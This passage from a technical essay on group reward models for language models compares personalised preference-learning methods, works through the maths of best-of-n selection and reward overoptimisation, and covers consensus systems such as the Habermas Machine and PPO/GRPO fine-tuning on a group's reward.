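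They compared the methods on 84 simulated users. A language model played each user and followed two traits, such as preferring concise or informal responses:

| Method | After 5 answers | After 10 answers | After 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared components (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

These figures are accuracies in distinguishing preferred responses according to the paper's text, but win rates according to the table's caption, so the ranking is more informative than the exact numbers. A separate model for each simulated user needed about 25 times as many answers to match the shared components. But these users suit the method unusually well, because a few fixed traits explain all their choices.

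Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons, and tested the results on 15 more. The volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval of 57 to 77. The test doesn't show how much of this preference came from personalisation, because the volunteers didn't compare responses personalised for them with responses personalised for somebody else.

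A single weight on each shared component can also fail to describe a group whose members disagree. Suppose there is one component, and half the group has a weight of 3 on it while the other half has a weight of −1. When two responses differ by 1 on the component, 95 per cent of the first half and 27 per cent of the second prefer the response that scores higher on it, or 61 per cent overall. When the responses differ by 2, the figures are 99.8 and 12 per cent, or 56 per cent overall, so the majority shrinks as the difference grows. No single weight can reproduce this, because a larger difference always produces a larger predicted majority.

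A developer could instead fit weights for individual members and average their predicted votes. Freedman does part of this by having a "jury" of individual reward models vote on candidate responses. Fitting individual weights requires enough judgements to estimate each member's preferences, which a new group may not have supplied.

### Learning a good starting point

A model can also adapt by starting from well-chosen weights and changing them slightly. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, did this for robots that learn from comparisons of their movements. They trained a reward model on 10 tasks so that a few gradient steps would adapt it to a new one, such as opening a door. The model generally matched an earlier method's performance with a twentieth of the comparisons. In that test, a computer program judged the comparisons and the tasks had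 clear goals, so new comparisons were more informative than one person's choices between chatbot responses.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned starting point with shared components in a method called Meta Reward Modeling. Suppose the starting weights are 0.2 on religious content and 0.6 on brevity, and a new user prefers a long spiritual reply to a short secular one. The model had given this choice a probability of 0.40. A gradient step of size 0.5 therefore moves each weight by 0.5 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.30, raising the weight on religious content to 0.5 and lowering the weight on brevity to 0.3. The probability of the same choice rises to 0.55.

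During training, Cai and colleagues take such a step for each person using some of their comparisons, then test the adapted weights on the person's other comparisons. They adjust the starting weights and the components to improve the test results. The aim is to find starting weights from which one step helps, and these may differ from the weights that work best without adaptation. The weights for a person with few judgements stay close to the starting weights, much as shrinkage keeps the estimate for a rater with few ratings close to the average.

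Their training also gives extra weight to people whose choices the adapted model predicts badly. This could backfire with groups. If a group splits evenly on every pair, no model can get the average loss for that group below 0.69, so training would keep giving the group extra weight even though there is nothing more to learn about its majority.

### How the methods compare on real judgements

Cai and colleagues used real people's judgements of free text to test all of these approaches except Shenfeld and colleagues' version. The judgements came from 1,287 PRISM participants, with about six conversations each, and 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the models on half the people in each dataset, then adapted the models to each person in the other half using half of that person's PRISM conversations or 50 of their summary comparisons. Most methods used embeddings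 from the same existing reward model, which should capture differences in quality better than averaged embeddings from an ordinary language model.

The table shows how often each method predicted a new person's choices correctly. In the Reddit column, training used 150 comparisons from each of the other annotators.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.2% | 68.2% |
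| Preference module | 64.2% | 68.6% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.9% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.5% |

The preference module was no better than the pooled model on PRISM and only 0.4 points better on Reddit summaries. Results varied by about 1 point between random splits of the people, so the 0.4-point difference is not a clear gain. In Ryan and colleagues' earlier test, the module predicted individual users' choices only slightly better than chance. The large gains on surveys have not appeared in these free-text tests.

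Meta Reward Modeling beat the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.3 on Reddit. Cai and colleagues' main results are higher, at 65.2 and 69.8 per cent, but they use embeddings from a newer reward model, so they don't isolate the effect of the method. Without meta-learning, Meta Reward Modeling's accuracy on new PRISM users fell from 64.9 to 63.1 per cent, about the same as LoRe's.

Some of the gain may come from a better shared starting point, since adaptation on PRISM was a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, which changes two weights only slightly. But accuracy on new users rose when they supplied more examples, so adaptation also seems to contribute.

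The method was right on only 37.9 per cent of choices for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users, but chance alone could produce a figure that low. If the method's true accuracy were 65 per cent for everyone, and each person had ten test pairs (an invented figure), the worst-predicted tenth would still average about 37 per cent.

*LoRe* reports better adaptation to new users than the methods it was compared with, but here its method did worse than the pooled model on PRISM. Judging by the difference between the two datasets, this may be because one person's judgements from three conversations are not enough to set even a few weights, while 50 comparisons are more useful. The results also differ greatly from those for Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users. Real people are less consistent than a language model following two traits, and they share many of their preferences with everyone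 else.

All these figures are for individuals. Groups could be easier because they have more data. A hundred PRISM participants have about 600 conversations between them, which may be enough to fit several weights without any special method. The main difficulty is then disagreement among members rather than scarce data. If the members split 60 to 40 on every pair, even a perfect group reward model will predict only 60 per cent of their individual choices. A fair test would compare predicted and actual vote shares on new pairs, and do the same for a pooled model to check whether adapting to the group helped.

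### Whether comparisons carry enough information

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, make a much stronger claim, that a transformer can't adapt correctly to new people from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They prove a much narrower result, but if the claim were true in general, the comparison version of the preference module could never work properly.

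Their theorem concerns a transformer with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form that only multiplies and adds its inputs. Let Δ be the difference between the features of two responses, and θ the weights that a type of person puts on those features. A person of that type prefers the first response with probability σ(θ·Δ). Each context example has an outcome z, which is +1 if the first response won and −1 if the second did. The layer reduces all the context examples to one summary,

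μ = the average of zΔ,

and predicts that the first response in a new pair wins with probability σ(μ·UΔ), where U is a matrix fixed during training.

Sun and colleagues' proof uses a single feature, with Δ equal to +1 or −1 equally often. The summary is then the share of choices that favour the feature minus the share that go against it. If θ is 1, people choose the response with more of the feature 73 per cent of the time, so the summary settles at 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. A correct prediction requires Uμ to equal θ, but the value of U that achieves this depends on θ:

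| True weight θ | Summary μ | U needed | Predicted share if U = 3 | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 80% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 2.6 | 91% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 4.1 | 95% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.995 | 6.0 | 95% | 99.8% |

No single U is right for everyone, however many comparisons there are. In this example, the layer always predicts the right winner, and only its probabilities are wrong. With several features, the distortion can differ from one feature to another, so it could also change which response ranks first.

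The information about θ is still in the summary. With one feature,

θ = log((1 + μ)/(1 − μ)),

so a summary of 0.762 gives θ = 2 exactly. A linear layer can't calculate this logarithm, but a network with nonlinear layers can approximate it.

The same is true with many features. The average of zΔ tends to the average of tanh(θ·Δ/2)Δ, where tanh is a function that always increases. Suppose two different sets of weights, θ and θ′, gave the same summary. Subtract one summary from the other and multiply the result by θ − θ′. This gives the average over pairs of

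[tanh(θ·Δ/2) − tanh(θ′·Δ/2)] × (θ·Δ − θ′·Δ).

The two factors always have the same sign, so the average can be zero only if θ·Δ and θ′·Δ are equal for essentially every pair. If the feature differences span the whole space, as Sun and colleagues assume, then θ and θ′ must be equal, so different weights always give different summaries. In practice, logistic regression recovers the weights, and Shenfeld and colleagues use it to fit the weights for a new person.

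When preferences are very strong, it is hard to distinguish their strengths from only 20 comparisons, because the comparisons will often be unanimous: about 70 per cent of the time with θ = 4 and about 95 per cent with θ = 6. This matters little for picking the better response, since both weights favour the same one.

Sun and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small nonlinear transformer from 2019, on artificial comparisons. It predicted 92.5 per cent of choices correctly for new people whose weights came from the same distribution as in training, but only 69.4 per cent for people from a different distribution. The linear layer scored 93.6 and 78.3 per cent. They take this as evidence that limited model capacity doesn't explain the failure. But GPT-2 did worse on unfamiliar people even though it could in principle do the calculation that the linear layer can't. A more natural explanation is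 that it learned a rule that suited the people in its training data. This suggests training group reward models on groups as varied as those they will be used for.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In the model of decision-making they use, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce quick choices. If u is the difference in reward between two responses, then

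u = ½ × (average outcome z) / (average response time),

with time measured in the model's own units. When u is 2, the average outcome is 0.76 and the average time is 0.19, which gives back 2. The ratio is proportional to the reward difference, so a linear layer can use it without any distortion.

GPT-2's accuracy with response times rose from 69.4 to 87.5 per cent on the unfamiliar artificial people, but fell slightly on familiar ones, from 92.5 to 90.5. Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. With 16 context examples, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on a new set of people from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent.

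Neither experiment used text, where much of the response time is spent reading. At 240 words a minute, two 100-word replies take about 50 seconds to read, which could easily hide a difference of a second or two in decision time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

Their method also assumes that everyone in a group has the same weights, so it can't distinguish an evenly divided group from an indifferent one. The divided group would decide faster, but the average outcome is 0 for both groups, so dividing it by the decision time gives 0 for both.

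When a group's members are similar, the strength of a preference can also be measured by having several of them judge the same pair. If 88 per cent prefer the first response, the log-odds are log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, which is the reward difference that the response-time formula is meant to estimate. A developer could use these log-odds in the context examples instead of a single winner. For small panels, adding half a vote to each side avoids infinite values when the vote is unanimous. A vote of 9 to 1 then gives log(9.5/1.5) ≈ 1.8. Each context example would need ten judgements instead of one, so this method suits a group with many members who can each answer a few questions.

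## Choosing among sampled responses with a group reward model

The simplest use of a group reward model is best-of-n sampling. The base model, which is left unchanged, generates n responses, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. One base model can serve many groups this way, because only the reward model differs between groups, but every reply requires generating n responses.

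Choosing among 16 responses with a scalar reward takes 16 scores, one per response. Comparisons leave the constant c(q) undetermined, but this doesn't affect the choice because c(q) adds the same amount to the score of every response to the prompt.

### Picking a winner from pairwise predictions

Zhao and colleagues' untested proposal for a pair classifier is to compare every pair of samples and return the response with the highest win rate:

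win rate of rᵢ = the average of f(rᵢ, rⱼ) over the other n − 1 responses rⱼ.

Sixteen responses make 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs, or 240 calls if the classifier runs on each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons (30 calls in both orders), since each one eliminates a response. This saves a lot of computation if the classifier is a language model that must process both responses in every call, but little if it is the preference module, because the base model computes each response's embedding once and the module can then process all 240 inputs together.

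The two procedures can return different responses. Suppose the classifier predicts these shares of the group's votes for four responses:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 55% | 52% | 56% |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| C | 45% | 10% | – | 60% | 38% |
| D | 48% | 20% | 40% | – | 36% |

B has the highest average win rate, but A would win any knockout tournament because it beats every rival, which makes it the Condorcet winner. A scalar reward can't produce this conflict, since the response with the highest reward has both the highest average win rate and a predicted majority against every rival.

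The votes in this table could come from a group of 100 members in which 47 rank A first, 13 rank it second and 40 rank it last. In the same group, 40 members rank B first, 30 rank it second and 30 rank it third, and nobody ranks it last. Returning A satisfies the 60 members who prefer it to B, but gives the other 40 the response they like least. Returning B avoids that but overrules the majority. Halpern and colleagues report the classic complaint that choosing by average win rate can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

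The average is also less sensitive to small errors. If the classifier wrongly puts A's share against D at 48 per cent instead of 52, A's average falls by about 1 point and B still comes first. In the knockout, the same error makes the result depend on the draw. B wins if A meets D in the first round, but A still wins if it meets B or C first. A survey of the group would need about 2,400 voters to measure a 52 per cent share to within 2 points, so a model trained on a few dozen judgements can't reliably predict whether the share is above 50 per cent.

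That small error also creates a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. A maximal lottery can handle cycles. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a random choice among responses, with odds set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average. Here it would return A 71 per cent of the time, D 24 per cent and B 5 per cent. A predicted majority of 52 to 48 would thus be enough to give about a quarter of users D, the response with the lowest average.

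However, a response's average win rate depends on which other responses the base model samples. Suppose the model also writes five paraphrases of B, each of which ties with B and gets the same votes as B against everything else. B's average falls to 57.5 per cent and A's rises to 58.4, so A now wins. B loses because its easy wins over C and D count for less in an average that includes five ties. Merging near-duplicates before averaging would prevent this, though someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as duplicates. With duplicates merged, the average win rate seems the better default for a group reward model that has learned from little data.

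### How much a perfect scorer could gain

Suppose a scorer always knows which response the group prefers. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, where u = 0.9 means that it beats 90 per cent of what the base model would write for the same prompt. A fresh sample is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n samples has a rank below u only if all n samples do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n u^(n−1). The average of this rank is also its chance of beating a fresh sample:

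n/(n + 1).

A shorter argument gives the same answer. If we draw n + 1 samples and set one aside as the fresh one, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the best is among the other n with probability n/(n + 1).

The same density shows how far selection moves the output from the base model. The usual measure is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the responses that the system returns, of the logarithm of

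(chance of returning the response) / (chance that the base model writes it).

For best-of-n, this ratio is n u^(n−1). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is

log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Samples | Chance of beating a fresh sample | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples. Going from 16 to 64 quadruples the cost and adds 4 points.

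Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that both formulas are upper bounds when the samples are independent, though many researchers had treated the divergence formula as exact. The derivation above assumes that no two responses have equal rewards and that the base model hardly ever writes the same response twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With many samples, the system almost always returns the better output, but a fresh sample ties with it half the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate approaches 75 per cent, not 100. The divergence approaches log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing.

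Long replies rarely repeat word for word, so the formulas should be accurate for a reward model that scores each wording slightly differently. But people may not notice those differences. If the base model's replies to the grieving user are all paraphrases of just two messages, the members' own judgements will be more like Beirami and colleagues' two-output example.

The selected response's share of individual votes can be much lower than 94 per cent. Suppose the group splits 60 to 40 over every pair of responses. With 16 samples, the majority prefers the selected response to a fresh sample 94 per cent of the time, but that response wins only 0.94 × 60 + 0.06 × 40 ≈ 59 per cent of individual votes. Even a perfect group reward model can't do better with 16 samples when the group is this divided.

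In tests on individual PRISM participants, the best methods predicted only about 65 per cent of choices. If a group scorer ranked 65 per cent of pairs correctly, and true appeal and predicted score both followed bell curves, the highest-scoring of 16 samples would beat a fresh sample about 72 per cent of the time. At 55 per cent accuracy, it would do so about 58 per cent of the time. The scorer may well be less accurate on samples from one base model than on a dataset of responses from many, because the samples are more alike.

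Finding the best response in a list is also harder than judging one pair, because a single mistake can put a worse response on top. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests both on prompts from real users. In the list test, the scorer has to rank a good response above at least two worse ones. GPT-4o, scoring for helpfulness, was right on 82 per cent of pairs but only 64 per cent of lists. Llama 2 70B was right on 61 and 29 per cent. Both are old models, and the labels came from GPT-4, which agreed with people on about 75 per cent of a sample of the helpfulness pairs. *RMB* also found that list scores predicted success in best-of-n sampling better than pair scores did. A developer testing a group reward model should therefore have members choose from lists of responses as well as pairs.

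### What the base model never writes

Selection can't return a response that isn't among the samples. It can raise the chance of any particular response by at most a factor of n, since the response has only n chances to appear. In the measurements by Zhang and colleagues, a set of four independent samples contained a traditional reply only 15 per cent of the time. If every prompt had the same chance of producing one, sixteen samples would contain at least one with probability

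1 − (1 − 0.15)⁴ ≈ 0.48.

This is optimistic because prompts differ. Suppose half the prompts never produce a traditional reply, and for the other half a set of four samples contains one 30 per cent of the time. The average is still 15 per cent, but sixteen samples now contain a traditional reply for only 38 per cent of prompts. In the extreme case, 15 per cent of prompts always produce one within four samples and the rest never do, so extra samples add nothing. If the samples for each prompt are independent, sixteen samples contain a traditional reply for at most 48 per cent of prompts.

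Asking the base model for four different replies at once helps far more. It raised Zhang and colleagues' figure to 60 per cent, and four such sets would contain at least one traditional reply about 97 per cent of the time under the same optimistic assumptions. The formulas for win rate and divergence no longer apply, because they require independent samples. The deliberately varied replies may also be worse on average, so the scorer must be able to reject the bad ones.

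Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring sample even when none of the samples is suitable. If the reward model was trained on ratings, a low top score can indicate that none is suitable, and the system could then prompt the base model for a different kind of reply.

Beirami and colleagues analyse a related procedure, in which the system keeps sampling until a response clears a set threshold. If a tenth of the base model's responses clear it, the system needs 10 samples on average. The result beats a fresh sample 95 per cent of the time, with a divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3. Best-of-n needs 19 samples to reach the same win rate, but it stays closer to the base model, with a divergence of about 2.0. For a group whose preferred responses are rare, the threshold method needs a limit on the number of attempts, or it may run for a very long time.

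### When a higher score stops meaning a better response

A response can score highest because the group would like it or because the reward model overestimates it. Drawing more samples makes both kinds of response more likely to appear. Overoptimisation occurs when selecting for even higher scores yields responses that the group likes no better, or likes less.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the base model's responses pile up religious phrases without answering the prompt. The believers' reward model wrongly scores these above everything else and scores all other responses perfectly. Measure real appeal in standard deviations from the average ordinary response, and suppose that the faulty responses are at −2:

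| Samples | Chance that the samples include a faulty response | Average appeal of the selected response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.9 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.2 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.3 |
| 256 | 92% | −1.6 |

The average score keeps rising as the number of samples grows. A test with four samples would probably not reveal the problem, but by 64 samples it has cancelled most of the benefit. The harm comes from responses that are both rare and badly overrated. If errors only add normally distributed noise to the score, selection with a weak scorer helps less, but more samples never make the result worse.

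In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trace such errors to superficial features, like length or formatting, that often accompany preferred responses in the training data. They call a reward model's reliance on these features reward hacking, and note that rare misleading features typically appear when many responses are sampled.

Sparse data from a group should make this worse. Suppose a group doesn't care about length and has judged 20 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response. About half the time, one of the two lengths will win at least 12 pairs by chance. A model fitted to a 12 to 8 split would predict that 60 per cent of members prefer the winning length. With 600 independent judgements, a 60 to 40 split would almost never happen by chance. A reward model trained on few judgements may therefore learn many preferences the group doesn't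 have, and selection will favour samples that match several of them.

A reward model can extrapolate badly from accurate preference data if the training responses covered only a narrow range. Believers who preferred a reply with one mention of prayer to a reply with none may not want ten mentions, but a reward that is a weighted sum of features gives each extra mention the same credit. Choosing the highest-scoring response could therefore caricature the group, for example by picking the most religious of 16 answers to a question about tax returns.

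These predictions are based on how the models learn, and Srivastava and colleagues' experiments concern general quality. In Bansal and colleagues' best-of-64 test, selection still improved on the base model, but the reward models in that test were trained on tens of thousands of judgements by GPT-3.5.

The simplest precaution is to sample only a few responses and choose the number by asking group members to judge the selected responses. A developer can also keep the group's reward close to the pooled reward unless the group's data clearly support a difference, or average several reward models so that one model's mistake carries less weight. Averaging won't remove a mistake that all the models learned from the same 20 comparisons.

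Srivastava and colleagues instead add artificial training pairs. A language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as accuracy, and rewrites the answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. In other pairs, two answers are placed under an unrelated question and labelled a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore differences that don't help answer the question. Training on these pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 per cent. They also report consistent gains in best-of-n selection as the number of samples grew.

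A drawback of this method for a group reward model is that it assumes the language model can list every quality that matters. In PRISM, people differed consistently in how much they cared about length, so a feature that is irrelevant to one group may matter to another. The group's members would therefore have to check the list. The tie-labelled pairs could still help with the tax return problem by training the reward model to give no credit for religious language in an answer to the wrong question.

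Another option is to choose more carefully which pairs the group judges, since it can judge only a few. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking people about pairs whose winner is still in doubt. Suppose the difference in reward between two responses plausibly lies between 0.5 and 2.5 for one pair, and between −0.2 and 0.4 for another. Zhao and Jun would ask about the second pair, because the winner of the first is already clear. A common strategy is to ask about the first, because its range is wider. They report that their method produces more accurate reward models and better best-of-n results than existing methods do with the same number of labels.

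Their analysis assumes one set of true preferences and no exact ties. A divided group may split 52 to 48 on a pair, and finding out which side is ahead would use up the budget on a choice that hardly affects the group's total satisfaction. To guard against overoptimisation, it would make more sense to collect judgements on the responses that the current reward model scores highest, since members will receive those.

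### Predicting each member's preference and combining the predictions

Two systems from Google DeepMind come closest to using a group's predicted preferences to choose free text. Both write a statement that the members of a small group could all endorse. They predict each member's preference and combine the predictions, rather than learning one reward for the group.

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) put participants in the UK into groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, generated 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions. A reward model then predicted how much a member would agree with a statement, given the question and that member's opinion. To train the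 reward model, the researchers had people rate six statements at a time on a scale from 1 to 7, and converted each person's six ratings into up to 15 pairwise comparisons.

The system combined the predicted scores u₁ to u_m of the group's m members with a welfare function:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + u_m^(1−α)) / m]^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how much weight goes to the least satisfied members. At α = 0, W is the ordinary mean. At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, W is the m-th root of the product of the scores. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score. Suppose three members have predicted scores of 7, 7 and 2 for one statement, and 5, 5 and 4 for another. The first statement has the higher mean, 5.3 to 4.7, but the second has the higher product, 100 to 98, and the higher minimum, 4 to 2.

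Bakker and colleagues used the mean in their main tests:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Against statements from Chinchilla with instructions but no fine-tuning | preferred more than 70% of the time |
| A member's favourite of three statements against their favourite of the other members' opinions | preferred 65% of the time |
| Questions on which the group had started out divided | unanimous support on 41% |

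The second comparison flatters the system, since the members had written their opinions to state their own views and not to win agreement.

The best test of selection itself compares the full system, which chooses from 16 statements, with the same fine-tuned model writing only one. Participants agreed more with the chosen statement, but the gain was small, at 0.12 in the researchers' regression (standard error 0.05), compared with 0.40 from fine-tuning the model to write good statements. All 16 candidates came from a model that had already read every member's opinion, which may have left little for selection to improve. Selection could help more with a base model that knows nothing about the group.

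Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements fitted the group by secretly leaving some members' opinions out of the process. Those members rated their agreement about half a point lower than the others did on the 7-point scale, but their ratings of quality were almost the same. So people's agreement with a statement depended partly on whether their own opinions had gone into it.

Changing the welfare function did not reliably change the average or lowest agreement in the group. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the mean already took minority views into account. Another reason may be that training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in each member's scores. The constant can't affect which statement has the highest mean, but it can make one member look like the least satisfied for every statement. A rule that protects the lowest score would then protect that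 member even when someone else is less satisfied.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the successor system, the Habermas Machine. It avoids comparing scores across people by turning each member's predicted scores into a ranking of the candidate statements, then using the rankings as votes in a simulated election. The members read the leading statements, rank them themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to produce a revised set of statements.

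The essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* gives the example of choosing among 32 candidates with a voting rule such as the Schulze method. If one response beats every rival, the Schulze method elects it, so it would choose A in the four-response example. Adding paraphrases of B wouldn't change that, because the rule ignores duplicates. The essay argues for rankings over scores, saying that adding up scores treats strength of feeling as comparable between people and rewards exaggeration. The voting rule determines which members the rankings protect. The average win rate would choose B, which nobody ranks last, while the Schulze method chooses A even though 40 members rank it last.

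Tessler and colleagues tested the system against human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, one randomly chosen participant was trained to write statements for the other five and received a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but people still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine revised their statements.

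In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have done so merely because it came later and they had worked for it. To test this, the researchers had a version of the system that hadn't seen the criticisms write some of the new statements. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the criticisms, so members' feedback on a draft added something that the first round had missed.

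*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* reports that the simulated election contributed most to the members' endorsement, based on tests that removed parts of the system. This result favours selection more than Bakker and colleagues' small gain does, but the two systems differ in too many ways to say why. The essay also warns that the election is fair only if the reward model predicts everyone's preferences equally well. Language models may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views, in which case even a fair voting rule would count inaccurate votes. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, raises the broader objection that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic deliberation. That matters less for a chatbot reply, which doesn't replace a discussion among the members.

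A developer could use the same design for a larger group by predicting the preferences of a representative panel. With 50 panel members and 16 candidate replies, this takes 800 predictions per prompt, compared with 16 for a single group reward. It would preserve disagreements that a single reward hides, and the developer could choose the voting rule openly. But the predictions would be harder to make. Bakker and colleagues' reward model had as input what each person had just written about the question, while a chatbot gets prompts on which the panel has said nothing. The developer would have to rely on members' past judgements of other responses, and models that use such judgements have so far predicted individual choices only slightly better than a pooled model does. Errors that differ from member to member would partly cancel across the panel, but a mistake about what all believers like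 would remain.

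## Fine-tuning the language model on a group's reward

Best-of-16 sampling generates 16 responses for each reply the user sees. Fine-tuning moves the extra sampling and scoring into training. The developer samples many responses, scores them with the group reward model, and adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. After training, the language model generates only one response per reply, without using the reward model.

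Best-of-16 generates 15 more responses per request than a fine-tuned model, so if training takes as much computation as generating 600,000 responses (an invented figure), fine-tuning uses less computation in total after 40,000 requests. A national chatbot would reach that number quickly, but a small online community might never reach it. Fine-tuning also helps when the replies a group likes are rare. Best-of-n selection can make such a reply at most n times as likely, and fine-tuning has no such limit. However, training still has to sample a reply before it can reinforce it.

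Selecting replies with a reward model is easier to revise than fine-tuning, because when a group supplies new judgements, the updated reward model can be used from the next request, while a fine-tuned language model needs more training. It therefore makes sense to try a group reward by selection first. Zhao and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on their module's scores where running an extra model for every reply is undesirable, but they didn't test this.

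### The objective and its optimum

Let π₀ be the policy before fine-tuning. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r_g(q, r)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average group reward of the responses that π generates. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as π moves away from π₀, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, the best policy would always generate the highest-scoring response, even if that response scored highest only because of an error in the reward model.

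The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(r | q) = π₀(r | q) × e^(r_g(q, r)/β) / Z(q),

where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z(q) − β × KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. Only the second part depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

Suppose the base model gives the grieving user a spiritual reply 10 per cent of the time and a secular one 90 per cent of the time, and the believers' rewards for these replies are 2 and 0. The best policy gives the spiritual reply 45 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 86 per cent of the time with β = 0.5.

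### One training step

Developers can't calculate π* directly, because Z(q) is a sum over every possible response. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approaches it by small steps. Suppose that β is 0.5 and training has already raised the spiritual reply's probability from 10 to 20 per cent. One update then works like this:

1. The policy writes a response, in this case the spiritual reply.
2. The group reward model gives it a score of 2.
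3. The reply is now twice as likely as it was under π₀, so the penalty is 0.5 × log 2 ≈ 0.35, which leaves 1.65.
4. A value model, which learns alongside the policy, predicts the average penalised reward for this prompt. The secular reply's is 0.06, so a perfect prediction is 0.2 × 1.65 + 0.8 × 0.06 ≈ 0.38. The spiritual reply beats this by about 1.3, which is its advantage.
5. Because the advantage is positive, the update raises the reply's probability. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, this sample stops contributing once the probability passes 24 per cent, and the policy then writes new samples.

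If the policy had written the secular reply, the advantage would have been about −0.3 and the update would have made that reply less likely. When the probability of the spiritual reply reaches 86 per cent, both replies have a penalised reward of 0.92, so both advantages are zero and training has reached the optimum. In practice, PPO makes these adjustments token by token.

PPO needs a lot of memory, since it uses a policy, a value model, a reward model and a copy of π₀. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage as

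(its reward − the average reward) / (the standard deviation of the rewards).

The reward can come from any source. For example, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes GRPO training that uses people's ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the reward.

GRPO here always means group relative policy optimisation, in which a group is a set of sampled responses. Group robust preference optimisation, a different method that appears below, has the same abbreviation, but its groups are sets of people.

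### Why the scale of a group's reward matters

Adding a constant c(q) to every response's reward also multiplies Z(q) by e^(c(q)/β), which cancels the change exactly, so the policy stays the same. Comparisons leave this constant undetermined, but that doesn't matter when a policy serves one group.

The scale of the reward matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Suppose 88 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another prefer the spiritual reply. The Bradley-Terry reward gaps between the two replies are then about 2 and 0.41. With β = 0.5 and the same base model, fine-tuning raises the probability of the spiritual reply from 10 to 86 per cent for the first group, but only to 20 per cent for the second.

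It may be right to change the model less for a divided group. But careless judgements also shrink the gaps between rewards, and training on majority labels widens them, so the same β can lead to strong optimisation for one group and weak optimisation for another without good reason. Developers could choose β separately for each group so that every policy moves equally far from π₀, or try several values and ask members which results they prefer.

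GRPO removes the scale of the rewards by dividing by their standard deviation. Four responses with rewards of 2, 0, 0 and 0 get the same advantages as four with rewards of 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. This gives groups equal weight regardless of the scale of their rewards, but it also means that a trivial preference affects training as much as a strong one.

### Using the preference module as a reward

Zhao and colleagues' module takes embeddings from the base model as input, and fine-tuning changes the embeddings that the model produces. If the module used the policy's embeddings during training, its score for the same reply could change as the policy is updated.

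The developer therefore needs a frozen copy of the base model to supply the embeddings. PPO already runs a frozen copy of π₀ on every sampled response to calculate the KL penalty, so getting the embeddings from that copy takes almost no extra computation. The module is tiny compared with the model. However, if π₀ is a later version than the one whose embeddings the module was trained on, the developer must keep both versions or retrain the module.

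### Turning pairwise predictions into rewards

PPO and GRPO need a number for each response, which a pair classifier doesn't provide. One solution is to compare every sampled response with the same reference response. If the classifier gives response r a probability f of beating the reference, the reward can be

log(f/(1 − f)).

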